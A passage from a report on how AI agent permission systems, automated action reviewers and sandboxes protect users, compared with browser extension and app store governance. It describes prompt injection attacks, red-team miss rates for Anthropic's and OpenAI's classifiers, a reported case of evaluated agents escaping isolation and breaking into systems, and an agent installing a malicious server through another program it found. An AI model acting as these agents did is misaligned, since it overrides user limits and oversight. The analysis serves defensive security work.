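| Average time, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Rules written in advance did worst, mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask", which probably felt cautious, for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, they were prompted about 199 overreach actions and approved 133. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow".

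It is less clear why these participants approved more often than the others. People who chose "never" for private data didn't see prompts about it, and losing those likely refusals could raise the approval rate for the remaining prompts. But that can't explain why the group blocked less overreach overall, since the "never" rules blocked those actions anyway. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs. Yan added more people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them. The difference between the rules group and the group asked to approve every action is reasonably secure, but the difference from the group asked only when the model referred an action is not secure once Yan corrects for the number of comparisons.

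Users sometimes welcome overreach. Of the participants asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, which they had not requested. Only 35% let it read their bank transactions, and 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the phone call, they blocked 68% of the overreach. Someone who accepts a $12 insurance policy when asked may want it, so some of these approvals were decisions, not mistakes. But participants in the rules group also approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take.

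### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Anthropic found that automated review did far better than people. In Yan's experiment, people who reviewed every action themselves blocked slightly more than people who had a model to help them. Taken at face value, Anthropic's result favours replacing the approval prompt, while Yan's favours keeping it.

Much of the conflict comes from a difference in who made the final decision. Anthropic's classifier blocked commands itself, while Yan's model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. The model referred all seven overreach actions, so the 53.9% measures what participants did after the model had flagged the overreach for them. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also 3 of the 11 actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport. Yan's results therefore don't show that people spot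 overreach better than a model does.

How well people did still differed between studies. Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach when every action needed their approval. With the simplest prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, people blocked 45%.

| | Anthropic | Yan | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Professional testers | People outside the software industry | Volunteers from social media |
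| Harmful or unrequested actions | 1 per session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| What people saw | A command | A plain description of the effect | A short description of the action |
| Participants' main job | A coding task | Supervising the assistant | Judging requests |
| Blocked by people | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% |

The most obvious difference is how often something was wrong. Yan's participants met an unrequested action more than one time in three, so they had good reason to keep looking. A tester who had approved 50 harmless commands had learned that approving was always right. Real use is much closer to the tester's situation, and Hossain and colleagues say that future studies should vary the proportion of harmful requests.

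The wording probably matters as well. Most adults understand a request to read their private messages, while even a developer may have to work out what a long command does. Attention also matters, and the testers were trying to finish a coding task while Yan's participants had nothing else to do. Professional experience evidently wasn't enough to make up for the other differences, but we can't tell from the studies which difference mattered most because they all changed at once.

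To settle the question, a study would need to vary these factors separately. It could compare developers with non-experts, commands with plain descriptions, one harmful action in 50 with one in three, and people working alone with people who see only the actions a model refers to them. It could also test the model by itself on the same actions. The four comparisons make 16 combinations for human participants, and a sample the size of Anthropic's would put about 65 people in each. The harmful action should appear at a random point while people are busy with a task of their own, and the researchers should count the harmless actions that each reviewer refuses.

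A study of whether users catch rare problems would have to be large because rare events produce little data. Yan got 238 decisions about overreach from the 34 people who approved every action, while Anthropic got only one useful decision from each tester. The evidence so far suggests that non-experts can catch a fair share of unwanted actions when the descriptions are plain and the problems are frequent, but nobody has shown that they can do so when problems are rare.

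### The choices current products offer

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June. They found that the commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and a model that approves actions but gives them little explanation or control. This matters particularly to non-experts, because all of the agents except Codex were Claude and ChatGPT products for general use.

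Sometimes users couldn't even see the choice. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but Michael and Roesner saw the chatbot create an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had inferred permission from their request. They couldn't turn this behaviour off without blocking the tool or always allowing it. In Claude Cowork, they found no way within the app to permanently withdraw access to a folder. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action covered by a permission, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, used Gmail without offering any such permissions. Codex was clearer because users could turn its automated reviewer on or off, though only for all tools at once.

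The research proposals have different gaps. Michael and Roesner looked for systems that demand little effort from users, define their rules precisely and enforce them without relying on a model's judgement. None of the 21 did all three. Only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, which users need if they regret an approval or gave it while tired. Most of the commercial products handled this better.

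Anthropic has since moved further towards automated review. In August it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, though users can switch back to approving actions themselves. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans. The test results it published in August come from Claude Code alone, so they are weak evidence of how well automated review will protect non-experts who use the other apps for email and errands.

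## Automated reviewers and sandboxes

Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, taking back most of the decisions that permission prompts had left to users. It introduced the mode in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. The new default took effect on 14 August, and Anthropic scheduled the wider rollout for late October. In recent versions of Claude Code, auto mode is the default in the terminal and in VS Code on every plan.

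### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's current documentation gives the order of checks, and the first one that applies usually settles the matter:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks an action, an allow rule approves it, and an ask rule brings up a permission prompt. Auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
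2. It approves reading files and editing those in the project folder. Edits to sensitive files, such as .mcp.json, go to the classifier instead. The first time the agent's file tools read something outside the folder, the user gets a prompt.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and web requests. A recognised command to delete something critical, such as the user's whole home folder, brings up a prompt in the terminal. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command.
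4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In an automated run with nobody to ask, Claude continues without the blocked action.

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, except simple lookups. It doesn't read the files, web pages or emails that the agent has opened, so malicious instructions in a calendar invitation can't reach it directly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier also doesn't see the agent's comments, because they could lead it to a bad decision. Without this information, the classifier can't tell whether an agent that cancels a job the user never named looked the job up or made it up. A separate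 filter scans incoming content for hidden instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads it.

By default, the classifier blocks actions such as downloading and running code, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. The user can authorise many of these actions but has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. The classifier also applies restrictions the user states, such as "don't push", but it can lose them when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so only a deny rule is certain to last.

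### What the classifier misses

Anthropic ran the first tests itself, on actions from its employees' sessions and on invented attempts to steal data. It later ran a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and commissioned a prompt injection test from another outside firm, Trajectory Labs. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent evaluation.

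| Test in 2026 | Who arranged it | Material | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| March | Anthropic | 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | 5.7% |
| April | Ji and colleagues | 253 actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks, some harmless | 81.0% |
| Published in August | Anthropic with Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 12%, then 7% after changes |
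| July | Trajectory Labs, for Anthropic | 72 prompt injections, each tried 10 times | None of 720 attacks succeeded |

The 17% comes from about nine missed actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. It also reflects a choice to accept more misses in return for fewer false alarms. The classifier works in two stages, a quick check that tends to block and a slower review of whatever the quick check flags. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut those false alarms to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through.

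In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

Ji and colleagues tested this weakness with tasks that had a clear purpose but unclear limits. More than a third of the agent's actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier did not review. Among the 160 actions it reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. They attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to their harder tasks. The tasks came from the work of running computer systems, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. But most project edits still skip it, and non-experts often give instructions as vague as "deal with it".

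The pilot with Apollo Research led Anthropic to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7% covers both these attacks and the ones Apollo had shared. Anthropic published these figures; Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Anthropic made the recommended changes but gives no miss rates. Neither company says who paid for the pilot. Apollo designed the attacks to make the classifier fail, so 7% is not an estimate for everyday use.

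The strong Trajectory Labs result reflects Anthropic's models more than auto mode. Without auto mode, the same kind of attack succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The effect of a reviewer is easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded without restrictions and 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automated reviewer. The test left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions, and OpenAI had released a newer reviewer by the time Anthropic published.

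A perfect score on 72 scenarios also doesn't rule out other attacks. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that on 26 August the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four of every five attempts. Rehberger stressed that his samples were small.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox where it can read files, edit those in certain folders and run local commands, but can't use the network. To do anything outside these limits, it has to request approval, and in Auto-review mode a second Codex agent decides on the request instead of the user.

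*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how an automated reviewer reduces approval prompts, using 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After those denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

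| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What skips review | File reads, most project edits, actions that match narrow allow rules | Anything the sandbox and existing rules already allow |
| What the reviewer reads | The user's messages and the agent's actions | The same, plus the agent's visible comments and the output of its tools |
| What happens after repeated refusals | Three in a row or 20 in a session bring back prompts | Three in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn |

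The details for Codex come from OpenAI's *Auto-review* as it stood in May. OpenAI's reviewer has more context for its decisions, but hostile text in tool output can reach it.

On synthetic tests, OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. Including attacks that delete or tamper with data lowers the second figure to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of those misses minor. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real sessions. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and the company doesn't expect such a system to offer firm guarantees.

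### Judgments and enforced limits

An automated reviewer estimates whether an action is acceptable, so it may allow a command one day and block the same command the next. In a sandbox, the operating system checks every attempt to open a file or connect to a network address against fixed limits. If an invitation leads the agent to try to read the user's private keys, and the sandbox blocks access to the folder that holds them, the attempt fails regardless of how the invitation was worded.

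Automated reviewers and sandboxes can work together. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands have no network access by default. If a command needs a particular website and the classifier approves the request, the sandbox opens that address for that command alone. The classifier can still approve a request it should have blocked, but the command can't then send data to any other address.

Users have to turn on this sandbox. Without it, manual mode enforces the boundary around the project folder only by asking the user for approval. Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user can. Even with the sandbox on, a command can delete the project folder. By default, Claude Code can also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, subject to the usual approval, but a strict setting turns off these retries.

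An enforced limit can fail if its rules are wrong or the software that applies them is flawed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an earlier flaw in Claude Code, which ran one network command without approval because its developers thought the command was harmless. A hidden instruction could make the agent leak passwords through that command. The paper also cites a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which agents under evaluation escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ordinary users are unlikely to face such an elaborate attack, but the incident shows that sandboxes need maintenance too.

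### Labels that follow the data

A sandbox controls what an agent can reach, but not what it does with information it is allowed to read. An email assistant, for example, needs access to both private messages and the outside world. Information-flow control addresses this by labeling data and checking the labels before the data goes anywhere. FIDES, a system for agents that Microsoft researchers described in 2025, labels each piece of data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and software outside the model checks these labels before every tool call.

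In the calendar errand, the software could label the user's request "trusted" and the stranger's invitation "untrusted". Once the model had read the invitation, everything it produced would also count as untrusted. If the model then proposed to run a command from the invitation, the software would block it, because a rule would allow commands to run only on trusted input. The software wouldn't need to recognise the attack or understand the command. The agent could still show the user a summary of the day's meetings.

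The same rule would block a harmless command from a colleague's invitation. Because a language model mixes all its inputs, the software can't tell which ones influenced a particular answer, so a cautious system has to treat the whole answer as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes separating these influences as an unsolved research problem. FIDES reduces this unnecessary blocking by keeping some untrusted text away from the main model and having a separate model without tools extract simple facts from it, such as a date. This works better for finding a meeting time than for carrying out an errand whose instructions are in the invitation. Someone also has to choose the labels and rules, and a non-expert user is poorly suited to do this.

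### What protection costs

Anthropic's March account calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability must be configured separately and anything that needs access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Gore (2026), in *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, ran into such problems when adding ready-made protections to Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code could not connect to its model until Gore allowed another outside domain. Codex's own network software conflicted with the sandbox, and Gore never got network filtering to work with Codex.

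Other protections also had drawbacks. A tool for blocking hostile content responded in only one of the nine tests aimed at it, and it wrongly flagged another security tool as an attack. Sending skills to an outside scanner worked well, but those tests took about two to eight minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds without the scanner. That wait is reasonable before installing a skill but would be too long before every action.

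An automated reviewer needs less setup, but still needs some. Auto mode initially trusts only the project folder and the online repositories already connected to it. Anthropic tells organisations to list their other trusted servers and storage, because the classifier otherwise blocks routine work with them. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one block. Presumably some of those blocks prevented harm and others only delayed work.

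### How users escape the controls

Many users have removed protections that got in their way. Anthropic reports how broad the allow rules written by Claude Code users were by June: 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% let the agent run programming languages such as Python freely, which is nearly as permissive. The share of users who had written rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. One user's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without protections.

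Anthropic's auto mode sets broad rules aside while it is on and restores them when the user leaves it. OpenAI instead asks users, in its guidance, to replace broad rules with narrow ones. Anthropic's approach is safer for people who have forgotten what they allowed months ago, although it overrides a choice they made.

Claude Code also has a bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks. Anthropic says to use it only in isolated environments. The first time someone starts it, Anthropic asks them in a dialog to accept responsibility for what happens. Later sessions don't show the dialog. A quarter of interactive sessions were starting in this mode, so many people were probably using it on computers that held their own files.

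Auto mode is clearly an improvement for these users. Anthropic said in March that it was "arguably a regression" for people who read every prompt carefully. By August the company was making it the default for both groups, relying partly on its experiment with paid testers. That default makes sense if few users read prompts carefully.

### Security parts ready to use

Users and small developers could avoid much of this work if platforms supplied protections already set up. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, based on two authorised attacks their IBM team carried out on commercial agent products in 2025.

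One assistant fixed bugs reported on GitHub, and its developers held that anyone who tagged a report for it had consented to everything it then did. But the IBM team could hide instructions in a report so that the assistant read them and the person tagging it couldn't see them. The assistant ran in a poorly isolated environment with access to copies of other customers' code. The monitoring didn't flag the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The developers had assumed that their existing cloud security was enough.

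It is unrealistic to expect a home user to build a good sandbox if professional developers with formal security reviews make these mistakes. Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to supply hardened sandboxes that a developer can add with a simple instruction. They also point out that users can easily weaken their own protection by accident because OpenClaw has many layers of permissions and complicated rules about which layer takes precedence.

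Gore built a small version of this idea. A single command installs an agent that starts in a sandbox, sends new skills to a scanner and refuses certain deletion commands. On 23 basic tests, the agent's score rose from 52.3% to 78.3%, and it passed every test of its three protections. The tests checked whether each protection worked at all, not whether it would withstand a skilled attacker.

One accident during the tests shows why protection should be on from the start. Gore asked the unprotected agent to install a malicious MCP server, which it had no built-in way to do. The agent searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A sandbox that confined the agent to its own folders would have prevented this, even though nobody had anticipated it.

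### Who answers for a miss

Anthropic chose the classifier, wrote its standard rules and decided which actions skip it. It still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and states in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". An engineer who knows when an action could affect a live system can follow this advice, but a non-expert would have to recognise the dangerous step in advance, because auto mode doesn't pause to show it. Anthropic's security page still advises users to review suggested commands before approving them, which they can't do once the classifier has let a command through.

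Microsoft, by contrast, describes security in Agent Framework, its kit for building agents, as a responsibility it shares with the developers who use it. By default, the kit runs every tool without approval, and Microsoft tells developers to require approval for risky ones. This leaves much of the work to developers, but they are at least professional programmers who know which tools they have connected.

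Who should be responsible for a miss depends on how it happened. Someone who turns on bypass mode and accepts the warning has given up the classifier's protection, and a user who explicitly orders a particular deletion can't fairly blame the classifier for allowing it. But in most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the classifier treated a vague remark as permission, which isn't enough under Anthropic's own rules, and the user had no opportunity to correct the mistake. A deny rule might have helped, but only if the user had foreseen the action.

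No classifier will catch everything, so a single miss doesn't prove that Anthropic was careless. But Anthropic, unlike its users, can study misses across many users and change the classifier for all of them. Anthropic also lets anyone print the classifier's full list of rules, so a researcher can show that the classifier repeatedly allows something the rules forbid. Anthropic would have good reason to treat such a report as a fault in its product, much as OpenClaw's maintainers do when a promised control fails.

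## How browser extension stores are governed

Browser makers had to decide who should judge third-party add-ons long before AI agent platforms did. Browser extensions are small programs, mostly by outside developers, that add functions such as ad blocking or grammar checking. Many can read the pages their user visits. When Google designed Chrome's extension system in 2009, it relied on users to avoid bad extensions. It has since taken over much of that work by gradually adding rules.

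### Google's first threat model

In July 2009, extensions worked only in test versions of Chrome. The Chromium Blog post *Careful! Extensions Can Bite!* (2009) warned early users that an extension that could count their new emails could also read and publish them. Google planned a gallery with ratings and comments to help people judge extensions. Until the gallery opened, Google advised them to install only extensions they had built themselves.

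The Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (December 2009) described the full design. Google had technical protections against bugs in extensions made by honest developers. Each extension declares the permissions it needs in a file called a manifest, so an attacker who takes over one that works only with Gmail can't use it to reach the user's bank. Chrome also isolates extensions in a sandbox, which Claude Desktop Extensions lack.

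Malicious extensions were harder to deal with, because some well-intentioned ones also record passwords and send them to a server. Google expected bad extensions to get a poor reputation and attract few users, and promised to remove any it discovered in the gallery. It reasoned that extensions from elsewhere added no new danger, because an attacker who can trick someone into installing a malicious extension could just as well trick them into running a malicious program. This argument resembled Culp's first law.

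### From any website to one store

At first, when a user clicked on an extension file on any website, Chrome showed a few warnings and offered to install it. Internet News' *Google Aims to Secure Chrome Extensions* reported that from Chrome 21, in 2012, users had to download the file and drag it into the browser. Chrome 25 then stopped other programs on the computer from adding extensions silently.

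Malware authors got around that change. Many legitimate programs come with a companion extension, and Chrome asks the user whether to install it. Kay (2013) explained in *Protecting Windows users from malicious extensions* that malicious programs were bypassing this question, and that the unwanted extensions were a leading cause of complaints from Windows users. Google could do little about files it didn't host, so it decided that Chrome on Windows would accept only extensions from the Chrome Web Store, with exceptions for employers and for developers testing their own work. eWeek reported that when enforcement began in May 2014, Chrome could disable extensions people already had until the developer moved them to the store.

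A year later, Leichtling (2015), in *Continuing to protect Chrome users from malicious extensions*, reported a 75% drop in requests for help uninstalling unwanted extensions. This is good evidence that the rule worked, although it measures only problems that users noticed. Google had exempted Chrome's developer channel, a test version, so that programmers could opt out. Malware began switching ordinary users to that version and installing extensions there, so Google closed the exemption. It also extended the rule to Macs.

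Attackers also abused "inline installation", a feature Google had offered since 2011 that let developers put an install button on their own websites, so users never had to open the store. Chromium Blog's *Protecting users from deceptive inline installation* (2015) shows an ad that looked like a software update but led to an extension. Google started disabling the button for extensions linked to deceptive sites and ads. By January 2018, complaints had fallen by 65% and fewer than 3% of extensions still used deceptive sites or ads, but those extensions drew 90% more complaints on average than the rest of the store, according to Chromium Blog's *Further protecting users from deceptive or confusing inline installation* (2018).

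In June 2018 Google decided to end inline installation altogether. New extensions lost the button immediately and existing ones in September, and Google scheduled the function's removal from Chrome for December. Chromium Blog (2018) explained that people who installed from a store page, where they could first read about the extension, were much less likely to complain about it or uninstall it. Part of that difference probably arose because dishonest developers preferred the button. Deceptive installation tactics continued after the change, and Chromium Blog (2019) announced another policy against them, this time for extensions in the store.

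### Checking what developers upload

Forcing everyone to use one store helps only if the operator keeps bad extensions out. The Register (2012) reported that the security firm Webroot had found extensions that offered to change Facebook's colour and then took the user's data, and that Google then said in December 2012 it would analyse every upload.

In *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*, Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues (2015) describe their system, WebEval. It analysed each extension's code, ran the extension to see how it behaved, and considered the developer's reputation. Human experts reviewed suspicious cases. Over three years Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of those submitted, and the researchers put the system's detection rate at 96.5%.

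Google removed half of the malicious extensions within 25 minutes of their creation. However, fewer than 100 that escaped immediate detection, about 1% of the known malicious extensions, reached more than 50 million users. The people behind them made money mainly from web traffic and tracking, so many victims would have had no obvious loss to report.

Every new extension and every update now goes through automated review, and Google's staff examine riskier ones by hand. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* lists new developers, dangerous permissions and large code changes among the reasons for closer review. Most reviews take a few days. In April, Benz (2026) apologised in *PSA* for longer waits after a surge in new extensions. By August, Google had brought review times back to normal and introduced a default limit of two extensions per publisher, with higher limits for those with a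 good record.

Google also rechecks published extensions, and it can disable copies that people have already installed.

| What Google finds | Store listing | Installed copies | What users learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor violation | Stays up while the developer has time to fix it, typically 7 to 30 days | Keep working | Nothing |
| More serious violation | Removed immediately | Keep working for several weeks; if the developer hasn't fixed the problem, Chrome disables them, but users can turn them back on | Nothing until Chrome disables the extension |
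| Malware or another extreme violation | Removed immediately | Disabled, and users can't turn them back on | Chrome says the extension contained malware |

Google's response to malware protects even people who never read security news. But when Google removes an extension from the store for a lesser violation, someone can keep using it for weeks without knowing it was removed.

### Manifest V3 and the ad blockers

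Google announced broader changes in the Chromium Blog's *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default* (October 2018). Users could now limit an extension to certain websites or require a click before it could read a page. Developers could no longer submit obfuscated code, which is code deliberately made hard to read. More than 70% of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions Google was blocking contained such code. Google also said that developers would need two-step verification, a second check at login, from 2019.

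The same post announced Manifest V3, a new version of the rules for building extensions, which Google released in November 2020. Its most useful security change was a ban on remotely hosted code. Before, an extension could pass review and then download new code from its developer's server. V3 requires the developer to put all code in the package that Google reviews. A similar rule for skills would prohibit Tidy Minutes from downloading its house-style file every time it runs. Liu and colleagues recommend V3 as a template for agent platforms.

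V3 also changed how extensions block content, which affected some of the most popular ones. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, found that five of the ten most used extensions in July 2023 were content blockers. Before V3, a blocker could examine each request the browser was about to send and use its own code to decide whether to stop it. Under V3, most blockers must instead give Chrome a list of rules to apply.

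Ad blocker developers objected that such a list is less flexible than their own code and can't support everything their extensions did. Raymond Hill, who develops the blocker uBlock Origin, made a separate, less capable version for V3 called uBlock Origin Lite. Critics also pointed out that Google earns most of its money from advertising.

Google answered that a blocker that only supplies rules doesn't need to see the user's traffic, and that Chrome can apply the rules more efficiently. It had already promised in a 2018 post to narrow access "while preserving important functionality". The privacy concern is real, because an extension that can watch web requests can copy a password as the browser sends it, as *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) explains. But V3 still lets extensions with the right permissions watch requests, and mainly stops them from blocking requests with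 their own code. The change therefore did less to stop spying than Google implied and made some useful extensions worse, so the case for it is much weaker than the case for banning remote code.

The transition was slow. Almost 62% of extensions still used the previous version in July 2023, after Google had postponed its deadline several times. Google turned that version off for ordinary users in 2025.

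### How long bad extensions stay

*Did I Vet You Before?* (2024) measured how long Google took to remove rule-breaking extensions from the store after the release of the offending version. Google removed 4% within a week and 13% within a month, while 59% lasted more than a year, including 23 extensions that lasted more than a decade.

The two studies counted different things, so this result isn't directly comparable to Google removing half of all malware within 25 minutes. Jagpal and colleagues included malware that Google caught almost immediately after upload. The later study covers violations of many kinds, and Google sometimes changes its policies, so an old extension may have broken no rule when it first appeared. The later study suggests that an extension that gets past the first review can stay for a long time, but it doesn't show that password-stealing extensions usually last a year.

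Hsu and colleagues collected data on 10,426 extensions that Google removed for containing malware between July 2020 and May 2023. They estimate that 280 million users installed one of these, though some people are probably counted more than once, since the total covers thousands of extensions. Google (2024) reported that less than 1% of installs from the store that year included malware. Both figures could be right, because Chrome extensions had over 1.6 billion active users, and a small share of that is still millions of people. Google's figure also leaves out any malware the company hadn't yet found.

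Store review does less to protect users from extensions that are vulnerable but not malicious. Half of the extensions that researchers found vulnerable in 2021 were still in the store and still vulnerable two years later. For users of these extensions, the permissions in the manifest may be the main protection.

### When a trusted extension turns hostile

Google introduced automatic updates for Chrome extensions in 2009 so that developers could deliver fixes quickly. Anyone who takes control of an extension can use the same system to send harmful code to all its users. Some attackers buy the extension from its developer, a practice that *Hulk* (2014) documented, and others steal the developer's account. Chrome asks users to approve an update only if it needs significant new permissions, and a popular extension often already has all the access an attacker wants.

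In December 2024, attackers used a phishing message to get into a developer's Chrome Web Store account and published a malicious update to the extension of Cyberhaven, a data security company. *JavaSith* (2025) notes that the update passed Google's review, and that victims' security software didn't flag it because the harmful code was mixed into an otherwise normal extension. Cyberhaven's users had chosen a product from a security company, so it's hard to see what more they should have checked. Google's plan to require two-step verification also hadn't stopped the attackers from getting access.

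Attackers compromised other extensions in the same way. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) reports that the affected extensions had 2.6 million users, and that another attack, which turned harmless extensions malicious, affected at least 3.2 million. The first figure counts users, not proven victims. Google's public user counts cover browsers that checked for updates in the previous week, and some of those may never have received the hostile version.

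The problem has continued in 2026. ModHeader, which changes the technical information that browsers send to websites, had 1.6 million installs and a good reputation. In July, *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that it had been sending the domains people visited to a third party's server. Google and Microsoft removed it after researchers warned about it.

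The next month, the security company Socket found 18 Chrome extensions and one Edge extension that delivered malicious code. The code targeted passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, according to Zanki (2026), in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) reports that 80,000 people were affected. In October, researchers linked 319 extensions with 13.4 million installs to a scheme that earned money by redirecting searches through its operators' servers, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic*. Google's checks had not kept those extensions from reaching a very large audience, whether or not they redirected searches from the start.

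Narrow permissions limit what a hostile update can do, but an attacker may not need many. *Beware EviLLM* describes an attack on people who use ChatGPT to write code. The extension used in the attack needs only clipboard access, permission to run on the ChatGPT page and a connection to the attacker's server. A user might grant all three to an ordinary tool for saving conversations.

### What worked and what users must still notice

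The store-only rule probably reduced harm the most in Chrome's early years. It sharply cut requests for help and let Google inspect and remove extensions. Review and remote disabling also protect users without requiring them to do anything. It's hard to say how much harm they prevent overall, because Google publishes most of the favourable figures and nobody can count the malware it misses.

The narrower restrictions on installation had mixed results. When Google closed one route, some attackers moved to the developer channel or to misleading install buttons. Complaints still fell, so the restrictions did more than push attackers to other methods. The later account thefts show that a good record can make an extension a more attractive target. They don't show that attackers had run out of other methods, since people were buying extensions to reach their users long before Google ended inline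 installation.

Google still expects users to judge quality from a store page. Until 2026, a "Featured" badge highlighted extensions that met higher standards. In *Chrome Web Store updates*, Bay (2026) announced that Google would retire the badge later that year because standards had risen across the store. Bay also called ratings "the strongest signal of an extension's quality", but Google's *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews* says that it doesn't verify whether ratings and reviews are authentic.

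Google is also giving more weight to recent reviews. This should help when an update breaks an extension or makes it annoying, but not when an extension steals from users without their noticing. Google's published review process also doesn't include telling users that an extension has a new owner. Someone who chose carefully years ago would have to follow news about every extension they use to learn that the developer they trusted had sold it.

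## How app stores are governed

A phone usually holds more third-party programs than its owner could investigate. *I do (not) need that Feature!* (Prange, Knierim and colleagues, 2024) found an average of 99 apps per phone in a study of 132 Android users. Apple and Google combine five controls to protect users, only one of which depends mainly on the user's judgement.

### What still works when the user chooses badly

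| Control | What it does | If the user makes every wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Keeps each app away from other apps' files | Still works, except for anything the user lets the app reach |
| Identified developers | Links each app to an account the store can ban | Still works for apps from the store |
| Review | The store checks apps and updates before publishing them | Still works for apps from the store |
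| Permissions | The phone asks before an app uses things like contacts or location | Fails |
| Removal | The operator blocks or disables a harmful app on people's phones | Works once someone has identified the app, unless the user has turned off scanning |

If someone installs every app they see advertised and taps "allow" each time, a malicious game could read their contacts and photos, but the sandbox would still keep it out of the banking app's files. A local MCP server on an ordinary computer normally has no such sandbox.

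Some permissions weaken the sandbox. Android's accessibility access, which exists to help disabled people use their phones, lets an app read the screen and press buttons in other apps. A malicious app with this access can operate a banking app without opening its files.

### Permissions at installation

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. Google did not review apps at the time, so security depended heavily on users reading the list.

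*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined whether Android users look at the permissions an app requests when they install it. The study surveyed 308 users online in September 2011 and observed 25 others choosing and installing apps the next month. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions, and 42% of the observed group didn't know the permissions list existed.

Few people understood the permissions either. Only 3% of survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly, and the average respondent got 21% right. The marking was strict, since respondents had to pick every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers were at least partly right. But people also did badly on a simpler question about an app they already used. Only 9 of 25 correctly answered whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. One person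 who got it wrong had some experience developing Android apps.

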